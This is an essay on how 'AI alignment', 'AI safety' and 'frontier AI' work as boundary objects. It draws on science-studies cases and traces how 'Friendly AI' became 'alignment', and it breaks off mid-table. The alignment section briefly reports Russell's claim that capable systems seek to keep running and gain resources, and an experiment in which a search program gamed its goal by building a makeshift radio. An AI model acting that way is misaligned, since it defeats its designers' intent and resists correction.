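# Boundary objects and the shifting meanings of "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "frontier AI"

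## Boundary objects and interpretive flexibility: the theory, 1984 to 2010

A boundary object is a thing or an idea that several groups use in shared work without agreeing on what it means. A sociologist and a philosopher introduced the concept in 1989 to explain how a natural history museum in California could rely on a zoologist, a rich patron, amateur collectors and fur trappers who each wanted something different from it. Researchers in computing, information science and management have since used the concept, often keeping only part of its original meaning.

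Three terms from artificial intelligence may be boundary objects. "AI alignment" is the work of making AI systems act as people want. Some researchers take that to mean following the values of a person or of humanity, while others take it to mean only trying to do what the operator wants. "AI safety" can mean preventing human extinction, or reducing the discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy that deployed systems already cause. "Frontier AI" means either the most capable models of the day or models capable enough to endanger the public. Researchers, companies, funders and governments have all relied on these terms without agreeing on what they mean. This looseness may have helped a field to form, or it may have hidden disagreements that later split it. By 2010, sociologists of science and technology had developed most of the theory needed to distinguish these two possibilities.

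### How one meaning wins: the bicycle

The theory starts with cases in which people end up agreeing. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) proposed studying technology with methods sociologists had developed for scientific facts. One of these methods is to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. For example, sociologists must use the same kind of explanation for why physicists came to believe in X-rays, which exist, and why some believed in N-rays, which do not. Under the same rule, sociologists of technology can't say that the modern bicycle won because it was the better machine, since people first had to agree on what a bicycle should be good at.

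In the late nineteenth century, many designs had an equal claim to the name "bicycle", according to *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, a later paper in the same tradition. The most famous was the high-wheeler or penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel. Young, well-off men rode it for speed and spectacle and saw it as a "macho machine", while women and elderly men saw it as dangerous. Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretive flexibility" for an object's capacity to mean different things to different groups. The differences went beyond taste, because each group had its own problem for designers to solve, and the solutions led to different designs. Some builders, for instance, put the small wheel in front of the high one.

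The idea of interpretive flexibility came out of Harry Collins's research on scientific controversies. Meyer and Schulz-Schaeffer (2006) distinguish three forms, which concern the truth of a finding, the usefulness of a thing and its relevance. This distinction helps when the object is a word. Disputes over a term like "AI safety" tend to be about which problems it should cover, which no experiment can decide, and are seldom about whether a result is true.

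Closure occurs when one meaning prevails or the dispute stops mattering. Pinch and Bijker describe two routes. In rhetorical closure, the groups concerned come to see a problem as solved, whether or not it has been. *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes on the bicycle case, gives the example of makers advertising their machines as safe. In science, rhetorical closure takes the form of a "crucial" experiment or "knockdown" argument that persuades the wider community but not the specialists. In the dispute over Weber's claim to have detected gravity waves, a rival physicist's experiment did much to discredit his results, even though it wasn't sensitive enough to challenge them. Physicists likewise kept citing a proof by John von Neumann against David Bohm's 1952 interpretation of quantum mechanics, with little attempt to check it. So a term can look settled to outsiders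 while specialists are still arguing about it.

The second route is to redefine the problem, as happened with the air tyre. Dunlop offered it as a solution to vibration, but sport cyclists did not mind vibration, engineers expected trouble, and many people found the tyre ugly. Then bicycles with air tyres began to win races. The tyre now met a need for speed, which sport cyclists did care about, and the argument over vibration lapsed without anyone winning it. By 1898, after what Pinch and Bijker count as nineteen years of invention, "safety bicycle" meant a low-wheeled machine with a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres, and riders took those features for granted.

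Closure can also be reversed. In the 1890s people saw the motor car as the clean alternative to the horse, but by the 1960s new groups had reopened the question and concluded that the car was dirty.

Pinch and Bijker also suggest a way to measure how far a meaning has settled, which suits terms well. They noticed that people attach fewer definitions, specifications and explanations to an artefact as it stabilises. They draw a parallel from Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, in which a scientific statement moves from "the experiments claim to show the existence of X" through "the experiments show the existence of X" to "X exists". By this measure, a word that speakers keep having to qualify does not yet have a settled meaning. Pinch and Bijker caution that the amount of explaining also depends on whether the statement appears in, for example, a research paper, a patent or a handbook.

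The account is weak on power. Ahmed et al. (2014) studied the recumbent bicycle, which is ridden leaning back, and found that negotiation between groups does not explain what happened to it. The cycling union, which governed the sport, kept recumbents out of racing, and this did more to settle what counted as a bicycle than any agreement between groups. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a paper on structural influences, makes a similar correction by drawing on organisational sociology and political economy. Studies that look for active groups also miss people who are affected by a technology but had no part in its design.

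### How people cooperate when no meaning wins: the museum

Pinch and Bijker had treated differences in interpretation between groups as a stage on the way to closure. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, considered the possibility that the groups never converge and the work gets done anyway. Their general claim is that "[c]onsensus is not necessary for cooperation nor for the successful conduct of work."

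They studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, between 1907 and 1939. They describe the people involved with the museum as members of different social worlds, which are groups held together by shared work, methods and commitments. One person can belong to several social worlds.

Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, wanted to extend Darwin's theory of evolution. He thought that changes in the environment drive natural selection, and to show this he needed records from the same places, over decades or even centuries, of which animals lived there and under what conditions. He also wanted to make the museum the scientific authority on the west coast.

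Annie Alexander, who founded the museum in 1908 and paid for it, was heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune. She was also a collector and contributed more than 20,000 specimens herself. She saw Californian nature disappearing and wanted to record it and to show the public what conservation and zoology could do. She was much less interested in evolutionary theory, but she cared a great deal about how the staff preserved and stored the animals, and she approved the museum's spending in detail.

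The amateur collectors wanted a part in serious science, legitimacy for their conservation work, and good days outdoors. The trappers who supplied animals that were rare or hard to catch mostly wanted money, though some would trade for hunting information or a carcass they could eat. In 1911 Alexander complained that two skulls from a trapper named Knowles had arrived broken, and wrote that it was next to impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head. The university administration judged the museum by the funding and prestige it brought. When the university's president wrote a letter judging it this way, Alexander took offence, and Grinnell told her that such men did not know any better.

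According to Star and Griesemer, a set of standard methods and the boundary object held this together. Grinnell instructed collectors to number everything from an expedition in a single series, to give the altitude and county of each capture, to write full notes even at the risk of recording much that seemed useless, and to "Attend minutely to proper punctuation".

The methods mattered because one careless label could spoil Grinnell's later comparisons. A dead animal was of little use to him without its label and field notes, which let him enter it in a list of the species present at one place. From many such lists, he and his colleagues drew maps of where groups of species began and ended. They laid these over maps of temperature, rainfall and other conditions, and looked for places where the lines matched.

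An amateur could follow the instructions without knowing any evolutionary theory. Star and Griesemer put it that the methods stressed "how" and left out "what" and "why", so that people with different beliefs about evolution, or none, could do the same task in the same way. The rules also had to stop short of ruining the fun. Grinnell asked for enough discipline to make the specimens usable, and otherwise left the collectors to their camping trips and private collections. (Sociologists later gave the name "standardised package" to a loose concept joined to a standard technique that others can adopt cheaply.)

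Star and Griesemer were revising an earlier account by Latour, Michel Callon and John Law, who had described how a scientist recruits allies by recasting their concerns in his own terms until everyone has to work through him. At Berkeley several people were attempting this at once. Alexander was recruiting Grinnell to her conservation project while he was recruiting her to his theory, and neither could push too hard without losing the other. Under those conditions each side has a reason to leave the shared objects loosely defined.

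### The definition and the four types

Star and Griesemer define boundary objects as objects that exist in several social worlds and meet the information needs of each. These objects are plastic enough for each group to adapt and robust enough to stay recognisable as the same thing across groups. They are loosely structured when groups share them and tightly structured when a single group uses them on its own, though many later users of the definition dropped this part. A boundary object can be a physical thing, such as a specimen, or an idea.

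The study distinguishes four types and says that the list is not exhaustive.

| Type | What it is | Example at the museum | Difference between groups that it handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | An ordered, indexed store from which each group takes what it needs | The museum's collection of specimens | They work with different units of analysis |
| Ideal type | A description vague enough to serve many places and exact about none of them | The species, a concept that describes no actual specimen | They work at different levels of abstraction |
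| Coincident boundaries | One outline that each group fills with its own contents | The state of California | They have different goals and gather data differently |
| Standardised form | A fixed format for reports from scattered people | The form that collectors filled in for each animal | They work far apart, under local conditions |

California is the most instructive of these. The collectors' and conservationists' maps looked like ordinary road maps and marked campsites, trails and good places to collect. The biologists' maps had the same state border but showed shaded "life zones", an ecological abstraction, inside it. Anyone in the alliance could support "preserving California" without committing to a theory. Grinnell could then build his riskier claims on that agreement, and the conservationists got information about the natural baseline that developers were threatening.

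A single museum may not be enough to support a general theory. Star and Griesemer call their discussion "suggestive rather than conclusive". They concede that it leans towards the managers, since Grinnell's and Alexander's papers sit in a central archive while the collectors' records are scattered, and the trappers' views reach the reader largely through Alexander's letters. The museum also succeeded, and one success cannot show that loose objects cause cooperation, because nobody has looked at museums that failed despite having equally loose objects. The study also lists other ways of dealing with clashing views, including coercion, silencing and imposing one group's picture on the rest. A footnote thanks an anonymous referee for pointing out the limits of a model built on cooperation.

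### What readers kept and what they dropped

The concept's popularity bothered Star. In 2010, the year she died, her paper *This is Not a Boundary Object* returned to the original article and identified three components of the concept in it. The first is interpretive flexibility. The second is the structure of the information and work arrangements that the groups need, which at Berkeley meant the labels, notebooks, shelves and payments. The third is the movement between loosely structured and more tailored uses of the object.

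She complained that much of the literature had concentrated on the flexibility and had often confused it with the movement. Flexibility only requires that "California" mean one thing to a hiker and another to an ecologist, even if the two never exchange anything. Movement requires somebody to carry material between the shared version and the precise one. For example, the collector's finds go into the life-zone map, and the map's results come back to the conservation society in a form its members can use.

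The online teaching guide *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects* recommends studying an object's context, which it considers more productive than cataloguing the object's interpretations. Its sequel, *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*, adds that an object linking two groups may be of no use to a third, and may stop working if the groups' needs or relations change. Star had taken the idea further in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a book on classification and its consequences that she wrote with Geoffrey Bowker.

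### Whether a word can be a boundary object

This makes it doubtful that a term by itself qualifies as a boundary object. The Open University's teaching page *Boundary objects* gives the word "model" as an example because an architect thinks of a physical thing and a mathematician thinks of a set of equations. By Star's criteria, this is a poor example. "Model" has several meanings, as thousands of words do, but the architect and the mathematician may never meet, nothing passes between them, and no work depends on the word. Neither would lose anything if English had a separate word for each meaning.

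The 1989 text also supports the opposite view. Star and Griesemer allow abstract objects, and one of their four types is a concept. "Species" is about as close to a mere word as a boundary object can come, but at Berkeley it was always used as part of a larger arrangement. A collector who wrote a species name on a label was filling in a form about an animal that went into a drawer, under a numbering system that a theorist would later use to draw a map.

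It is sensible to conclude that a term can be part of a boundary object but cannot be one by itself. Whether "alignment", "AI safety" and "frontier AI" are parts of boundary objects therefore depends on whether each is attached to something that several groups use together, such as a test, a dataset, a grant programme or a threshold in a statute. A list of definitions does little to answer that question. If a term has no such attachment, other concepts may describe it better. Political theorists use "empty signifier" for a term that unites groups because it has no fixed content, and "strategic polysemy" means using a word's several senses to gain from one while remaining answerable only for another.

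### Four questions for a shared term

Star's complaint can be turned into a test. The first three questions adapt what she asked readers to keep, though the wording is not hers, and the fourth adds Pinch and Bijker's concept of closure.

1. Do distinct groups use the term precisely in their own work?
2. Does some joint work pass through it?
3. Do they move between the loose and the precise senses?
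4. What happens when a decision requires one meaning?

The first question is whether the term has a strong structure within individual groups. Evidence would be a definition that a group follows in its papers, training manuals or statutes, and that excludes something. If every group uses the term as vaguely internally as it does in public, the term is merely vague rather than a boundary object.

The second question is what the counterpart of Grinnell's specimens is, and "model" fails it. The question needs care because money can produce cooperation without any shared object. Star and Griesemer note that the participants who did not share the goal of preserving California, including the university administration, took part through direct monetary exchange. Knowles, a trapper, could sell a scientific specimen without having any idea of what one was. Similarly, if a company and a group of academics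 work together under the heading of AI safety, they may be doing so because of the heading or because of a grant.

For the third, one would look for people who translate between the broad and narrow senses. They use the broad sense in joint work and the narrow one within their own group, and can explain how a result in one bears on the other. If this translation stops, the groups can drift far apart while still using the same word, and it may be years before anyone notices.

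The fourth question is where a hidden disagreement comes out. Much of the time no one has to choose between meanings, but a loose term is no longer enough when a regulator must say which models a law covers or a funder must say which proposals count. At the museum the awkward cases were small, such as whether to accept a skin with a smashed skull. Grinnell's standards decided the matter, since a collector or trapper who wanted money or recognition had to meet them. The trapper could still see a skin as merchandise. In larger disputes one group may win openly, as the makers of the safety bicycle did, or an authority may impose its meaning, as the cycling union did. The parties may also split the term between them, or sign a text whose wording they have deliberately left open, which diplomats call constructive ambiguity and which postpones the choice.

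The answers can differ between groups and over time. A term may link researchers to companies but not link either to the public, and it may pass all four questions in one decade and fail two of them in the next. Like the museum study, the test can show that groups worked together through a loose term, but not that they would have failed to do so with a strict one. Evidence for that has to come from comparison, ideally between fields that kept their central terms loose and fields that defined them strictly early on.

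## What loose terms did in earlier sciences

Immunology, cancer research, ecology and nanotechnology each grew around a term that its users understood in different ways, with different results. Immunologists and doctors have worked together around their term for decades, though immunologists still disagree about its place in the theory. Molecular biologists got much of cancer research to accept their meaning. In ecology, a term for a measurable quantity came to describe a general outlook. The engineer who made "nanotechnology" famous lost control of the word's meaning to people who thought his machines were impossible.

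### Immunology and cancer research

In the first half of the twentieth century, immunologists mainly studied the chemistry of how the immune system recognises particular substances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Biological Notion of Self and Non-self*, this changed after the Second World War, when transplantation and autoimmunity (the body's attack on its own tissue) began to matter to both laboratory immunologists and clinicians. Surgeons who wanted to know why patients reject grafts and biologists who wanted to know why the body normally spares its own cells could both talk about the "self". In the original theory, the body eliminates immune reactions against itself before birth and keeps those that attack microbes and other foreign matter.

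The historian Ilana Löwy used this case in *The Strength of Loose Concepts* (1992) to argue that vagueness can help a science. She argued that biologists and clinicians could collaborate because they did not have to settle what the "self" was. Her subtitle pairs "boundary concepts" with "federal experimental strategies", so the vague term was only part of her explanation.

The loose term may have played a small part in the collaboration. Fagan (2023), in *Immunology and Population Health*, asks how immunologists work so well with clinicians and population-health researchers when the groups lack major consensus on theories, methods or concepts. She explains this through features of immunology as a field, including its many-sided subject matter. If she is right, the collaboration might have gone ahead with a different term.

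The term "self" also left open the question of what the immune system is for. Discover's *The End of the Self* reports that, after almost fifty years of the self/nonself model, the immunologist Polly Matzinger argued that the immune system responds to danger and doesn't need a sense of self. Immunologists and clinicians went on working together despite this dispute about the foundations of the subject.

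"Cancer" was a loose term too. It covers more than a hundred diseases that share uncontrolled cell growth, and until the mid-1970s endocrinologists, immunologists, geneticists, virologists and others each studied it with their own methods. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, Fujimura (1988) explains how, within about a decade, many of them adopted a single approach. It combined the oncogene theory, which holds that cancer begins when certain normal genes become cancer genes, with recombinant DNA technology, a set of methods for joining, copying and reading genes. Fujimura interviewed scientists, administrators and funders, and observed university and company laboratories.

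Supporters of the theory claimed that it unified findings about chemicals, radiation, hormones, viruses and inheritance. Fujimura did not think such a claim could win over a field by itself. Laboratories had already committed their money to particular staff, skills and instruments, and their members needed publishable results before the next grant application. One tumour virologist told her that funders would not support anyone who asked them to wait five years for progress. Scientists therefore needed what she calls "doable" problems, which they could solve with available techniques and with equipment they had or could get cheaply, and whose results would satisfy an audience. A loose idea provides none of this, and adapting it for each group takes a great deal of negotiation and money.

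The techniques made the problems doable. In 1982 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a leading centre of molecular biology, published a manual of recipes, and companies sold the enzymes by mail order. One oncogene laboratory received so many requests for its DNA probes that a technician worked full time making and sending them. The laboratory eventually gave its stocks to a non-profit collection that charged only for maintenance and shipping. The biologist Walter Gilbert described a student with no experience of sequencing DNA who sequenced about 1,000 bases in seven months. A few years later, machines did this work routinely.

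The US National Institutes of Health spent $5.5 million on 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and $103.2 million on 648 in 1987. Some of this growth may be relabelling, since the agency only created the category in 1983.

The package also left less room for interpretation than Grinnell's instructions to his collectors, because the probes that laboratories ordered were built around particular hypotheses about what causes cancer. By Fujimura's account, molecular biologists imposed their definition of cancer as a disease of the DNA on much of the field, though clinical and epidemiological research without molecular methods continued. The theory's popularity is weak evidence that it was right. After one promotional talk at a cell biology conference, most of the audience were impressed but could not judge the difficulties in the data, and by 1984 researchers were joining mainly because others had. Fujimura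 returned to the relation between standardized packages and boundary objects in a chapter of *Science as Practice and Culture* (1992).

### Resilience

In ecology, the precise meaning of "resilience" came first. C. S. Holling introduced it in 1973 as a descriptive term, and ecologists later worked out how to measure it. They take a slowly changing condition that an ecosystem depends on, such as the amount of phosphorus in a lake, and estimate how far it is from the point at which the ecosystem would tip into a different state. The greater the distance, the more resilient the ecosystem is.

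From the 1990s, economists, political scientists, sociologists and planners took up the word "resilience" and defined it in their own ways. Brand and Jax (2007), in *Focusing the Meaning(s) of Resilience*, counted at least ten approaches. A 2005 study listed leadership, international aid, cultural diversity and the resolution of local unrest among the components of resilience in marine regions. Such a list makes it hard to decide whether a particular coast is resilient, or how resilient it is. People also want several of these things for their own sake, so writers had begun to use the word to recommend as well as to describe. Brand and Jax had the impression, not based on a count, that truly ecological studies were becoming rare and that the original meaning was "about to vanish".

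Brand and Jax still saw a use for the loose sense, because it let disciplines talk to each other and to policymakers. "Sustainability" had done the same for ecologists and economists, who had seemed to be opponents. But they also warned that people can agree on the need for sustainability while meaning different things by it, and that this may hide conflicts and differences in power. They proposed "ecological resilience" as the name for the measurable property and "social-ecological resilience" for the broad approach. *Is conceptual vagueness an asset?* (2011) similarly concludes that resilience research benefits from vagueness in some contexts and needs precision in others. However, using two names works only if the people who gain from the ambiguity adopt them.

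### Nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler tried the same solution after other people had taken over his word "nanotechnology". By his own account, he introduced it in the mid-1980s to describe what molecular assemblers would make possible. These proposed devices would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) summarises the hopes and fears in Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The hopes were that assemblers would build anything precisely and without pollution, bring people close to immortality and open the solar system to settlement. The fear was that assemblers that could copy themselves might threaten life on Earth.

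Other scientists came to use "nanotechnology" for all kinds of work on very small structures, so Drexler began to call his own goal "molecular manufacturing".

Richard Smalley was the most prominent of these other scientists. He was a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and said it started his journey in nanotechnology. For a decade he campaigned for a coordinated national research effort in nanoscale science, a field that in his view included carbon nanotubes but not assemblers. The US government funded nanotechnology in this wider sense through the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which it launched in 2000.

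People disagree about what politicians thought they were paying for when they funded nanotechnology. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that lawmakers who discussed its industrial potential were thinking of Drexler's molecular manufacturing rather than stain-free trousers. If so, this was strategic polysemy, since scientists would have raised money for one kind of nanotechnology and spent it on another. But the magazine took Drexler's side, and only the politicians' own speeches or hearings could establish what they had in mind.

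Drexler's meaning also brought public fear. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay in *Wired* titled "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* also drew on the possible dangers of nanotechnology. Smalley believed that speculation about the dangers threatened public support for the field. Anyone who depended on that support had a reason to keep assemblers out of the definition.

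Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible. He said a device would need many tiny fingers to control a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit around the atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three further letters. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers and that assemblers, like enzymes, would not need them.

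Smalley responded to the comparison with enzymes by arguing that they work in water and so cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials of modern technology. If Drexler meant a chemistry that worked like enzymes but without water, he asked what it was. Drexler answered that his design was mechanical. Computers, conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a tiny factory, and exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that would work reliably this way must be "very, very short".

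Drexler and Smalley also argued openly about funding and fear in their letters. Drexler accused Smalley of denying that assemblers were possible in order to protect the NNI's funding. He argued that the dangers were a reason for the United States and its allies to do more research, and that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. Smalley described a talk he gave to about 700 school pupils near Houston. Nearly half of the thirty essays he read beforehand assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

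Neither man persuaded the other. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) reported that US policy by then already excluded molecular assembly and rejected the field's original goals. That source was sympathetic to Drexler, and the NNI's own documents would be better evidence of the exclusion. Drexler kept asking for an independent scientific review. In another letter to *Chemical & Engineering News* in June 2004, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), he said he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but none who would endorse Smalley's argument that controlled synthesis needs water. This looks like what Pinch and Bijker call rhetorical closure, although Drexler was not a neutral witness to his opponents' views, and nobody had built an assembler that could prove Smalley wrong.

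Regulators, meanwhile, had to decide which powders and coatings needed special attention. In 2011 the European Commission recommended a definition of "nanomaterial" that depends on size and has nothing to do with assemblers. A material qualifies if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) The Commission admitted that there was no unequivocal scientific basis for any particular share. Scientific advisers recommended a statistical method that gave a threshold of 0.15%, but the Commission chose 50% because the lower figure would have covered too many common materials to be useful in regulation.

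The Commission reviewed the definition between 2013 and 2021, and one of its main questions was whether to raise or lower the 50% threshold, according to the *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022). It kept the threshold but changed much of the surrounding text. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority reproduces the 2011 wording. Bergeson & Campbell's *EC Revises Definition of Nanomaterials* (2022) quotes the main clause of the new version, NutraIngredients' *European Commission recommends updated nanomaterial definition* (2022) gives its rules on shape, and a European Commission staff paper (2022) explains the changes.

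| | 2011 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | "Containing" particles | "Consisting of" solid particles |
| Share of particles from 1 to 100 nm | 50% or more by number; 1% to 50% possible in specific cases | 50% or more by number, with no lower option |
| Very thin particles | Fullerenes, graphene flakes and single-wall carbon nanotubes below 1 nm count by name | Tubes and rods count if two dimensions are below 1 nm and the third is above 100 nm; plates count if one is below 1 nm and the others are above 100 nm |
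| Exclusions | None for low surface area | Single molecules; materials with a surface of less than 6 square metres per cubic centimetre |

A numerical definition did not give "nanomaterial" a single meaning in Europe either. BfR, Germany's federal institute for risk assessment, points out that the EU's cosmetics law predates the 2011 recommendation and covers only intentionally made materials. That law also includes materials with an internal structure at this scale, while the biocides law's definition depends only on external dimensions. In June 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, noted that the 2011 definition was still in use despite the revision. Particle size is difficult to measure, so even this precise definition needed a standard technique before people could apply it, and the centre had produced two reference materials to help laboratories with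 the measurement.

### What the cases suggest

Loose terms held groups together best when the groups shared more than the term itself. Cancer researchers shared manuals and probes, immunologists and clinicians shared patients to treat, and supporters of nanotechnology shared a federal budget. Users of "resilience" shared less, and they ended up with at least ten approaches.

Nobody kept control of a term by using it first. Only a minority of researchers in Holling's own field came to use his term for the measurable property he had described, and Drexler had to rename his idea. When someone had to choose a meaning, practical needs counted for at least as much as the science, as the Commission openly acknowledged when it set its threshold. In the American case, protecting funding is a plausible motive, but the evidence for it comes largely from Drexler and his supporters.

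These conclusions rest on a few cases that scholars picked because they were interesting. Most are successes, meaning that the term spread and the field grew. Loose terms that nobody took up leave historians little to study. Like the museum study, these cases also have no comparison group.

Cause and effect could even run the other way, with a field's growth loosening its terms. A field that is growing for other reasons, such as a new technique or new funding, attracts newcomers who stretch its vocabulary. A better study would follow many terms from the time scientists proposed them, including those that disappeared.

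## How "Friendly AI" became "alignment", 2001 to 2018

"Alignment" is recent enough that the people who introduced it can still disagree about where it came from. Many of them have worked at or with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make very capable AI systems beneficial. They published most of their discussions online, so the term can be traced almost from its first use. The documents show that MIRI and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell both began using the word publicly at the end of 2014, but what they had agreed beforehand is known only from people's memories.

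### Why MIRI wanted a new name

The older term was "Friendly AI". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used it to mean that any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans acts in ways that benefit humans and do not harm them. Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute, later renamed itself MIRI. K. Eric Drexler, who was losing control of the meaning of "nanotechnology" at about the same time, wrote one of the endorsements at the front of the book-length text.

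Yudkowsky said that "Friendly AI" referred to how an AI behaves, not to a particular inner design such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He admitted that twenty futurists would give twenty answers about which behaviour counts as friendly. Part of his solution was to let the answer depend on facts. He imagined a planet where two political camps fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side resulted in fewer accidents. He also wanted a perfect Friendly AI to do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. The term therefore covered the question of what is good as well as the engineering.

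Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, recalls that MIRI used "Friendly AI" to mean the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe, but outsiders got the impression that it meant only giving the machine the right values. By 2014 more researchers were taking an interest, and MIRI wanted a more neutral term.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "the control problem". MIRI objected to that term in *AI alignment*, an undated entry on Arbital, a website where MIRI researchers explained their ideas. To MIRI, "control" sounded adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. "Alignment" was supposed to suggest pointing the rocket correctly in the first place. The entry also rejects "AI safety", because engineers don't treat "bridge safety" as a separate theory from building bridges that stay up.

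### What happened in 2014

In Bensinger's account, Russell and MIRI were both looking to replace the term "the Friendly AI problem" in 2014, and neither liked Bostrom's term. Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both started to use it in public.

This story is uncertain for several reasons. Bensinger wrote it down years later, after a brief talk with Yudkowsky. Nate Soares, a senior colleague at MIRI, skimmed it and said it did not quite match his recollections. When asked at a public event, Russell said he had not coined the name. He also used "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book, which is surprising if he had disliked Bostrom's phrase, although he may have changed his mind.

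Shapiro and Shachter had already written about "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper that few people cited, and MIRI's earlier papers had occasionally described AI as aligned with human values. Nobody has shown that Russell took the phrase from either source.

His first known use of "the value alignment problem" dates from November 2014. The website Edge had published Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*, in which Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, compared the idea of AI to a religion that serves an elite. In his reply, Russell said the real concern was machines that are very good at making decisions. Such a machine chooses actions that score highly on a utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Russell saw two difficulties:

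1. The utility function may not match the values of the human race, which are very hard to pin down.
2. Any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

Russell explained the first difficulty with simple mathematics. Suppose that the outcome depends on *n* variables, and the designer's objective includes only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The machine will push any of the remaining *n* − *k* variables to an extreme if doing so improves the score even slightly. For example, a delivery robot whose objective includes only speed gets no reward for slowing down for pedestrians. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

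Russell wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford quoted the passage on its website. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that Russell advised, reported it on 8 December 2014 in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*.

MIRI published its own definition two weeks later, on 23 December 2014 (*Our new technical research agenda overview*). In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

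### Whether Russell and MIRI meant the same thing

Bensinger recalls that Russell and MIRI gradually discovered they had understood "Friendly AI" differently and had carried the difference over to "alignment". Russell wanted AI to have good goals and to defer to humans. MIRI wanted good outcomes by whatever technical means worked, including limiting what an AI can do and "boxing" it, or confining it so that it cannot affect the outside world.

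The documents from 2014 and 2015 partly support him. Soares and Fallenstein named three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Four of their six research topics fell under the first challenge, and only one concerned how a machine could learn what to value. In one experiment they cited, a search program was meant to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. They used the case to argue that testing is not enough, and that researchers also need a theory of why a system will keep working as intended.

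Russell was more interested in values. In another contribution to Edge, he suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what reward that person is pursuing. He thought domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values, so the work would be useful long before superintelligence. His undated slides on value alignment, on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on AI risk, list the obstacles: people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and values differ between individuals and cultures. Russell concluded that moral philosophy would become "a major industry".

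Other documents make the contrast less clear. Yudkowsky's 2001 text does define friendliness by behaviour, as Bensinger says. But Yudkowsky also rules out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence, and he advises designers to assume they cannot constrain an AI by force, which leaves little room for boxing. Bensinger has written elsewhere that he would not necessarily count isolating an AI from networks as alignment research.

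MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) also used Russell's phrase. It announced a site for technical discussion of "value alignment", meaning how to get machines to understand and pursue the goals their developers intended. This meaning is narrower than "beneficial goals", because developers can intend harm. According to Bensinger, by July 2016 MIRI was using "aligned" as shorthand for aligned with the operators' interests.

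The emphasis differed from the start, but the two parties were not clearly divided over it. MIRI itself used the word in several ways within two years. Only Bensinger's recollection supports the claim that each side was unaware of the difference.

### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, used the term "control" before he adopted "alignment". In February 2016 he was writing *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. That November, Christiano (2016) still treated safety, control and alignment as different problems in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*. He used "control" for preventing AI systems from competently pursuing the wrong thing, and "alignment" for building systems that share human values.

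Christiano switched to "AI alignment" in 2017, after an email discussion with several people from MIRI. Bensinger disliked "control" and suggested "AI alignment" for the problem of getting an AI to act on its developers' behalf, which Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem. Christiano later thought he had probably misunderstood what Bensinger meant.

Christiano published his own definition on 7 April 2018, in an essay called "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'": an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compared A to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but may misunderstand an instruction or miss a side effect. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

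In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Whether A is trying to do what H wants depends on how one reads "what H wants". On what philosophers call the *de dicto* reading, which concerns the description, A is trying to get whatever H wants but is mistaken about what that is. On the *de re* reading, which concerns the thing itself, H wants oranges and A is not trying to get them. Christiano chose the *de dicto* reading, so he counts A as aligned.

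A few variations on the example separate trying from succeeding:

| What A does | Is A trying to do what H wants (*de dicto*)? | Does H get oranges? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys apples, believing H prefers them | Yes | No |
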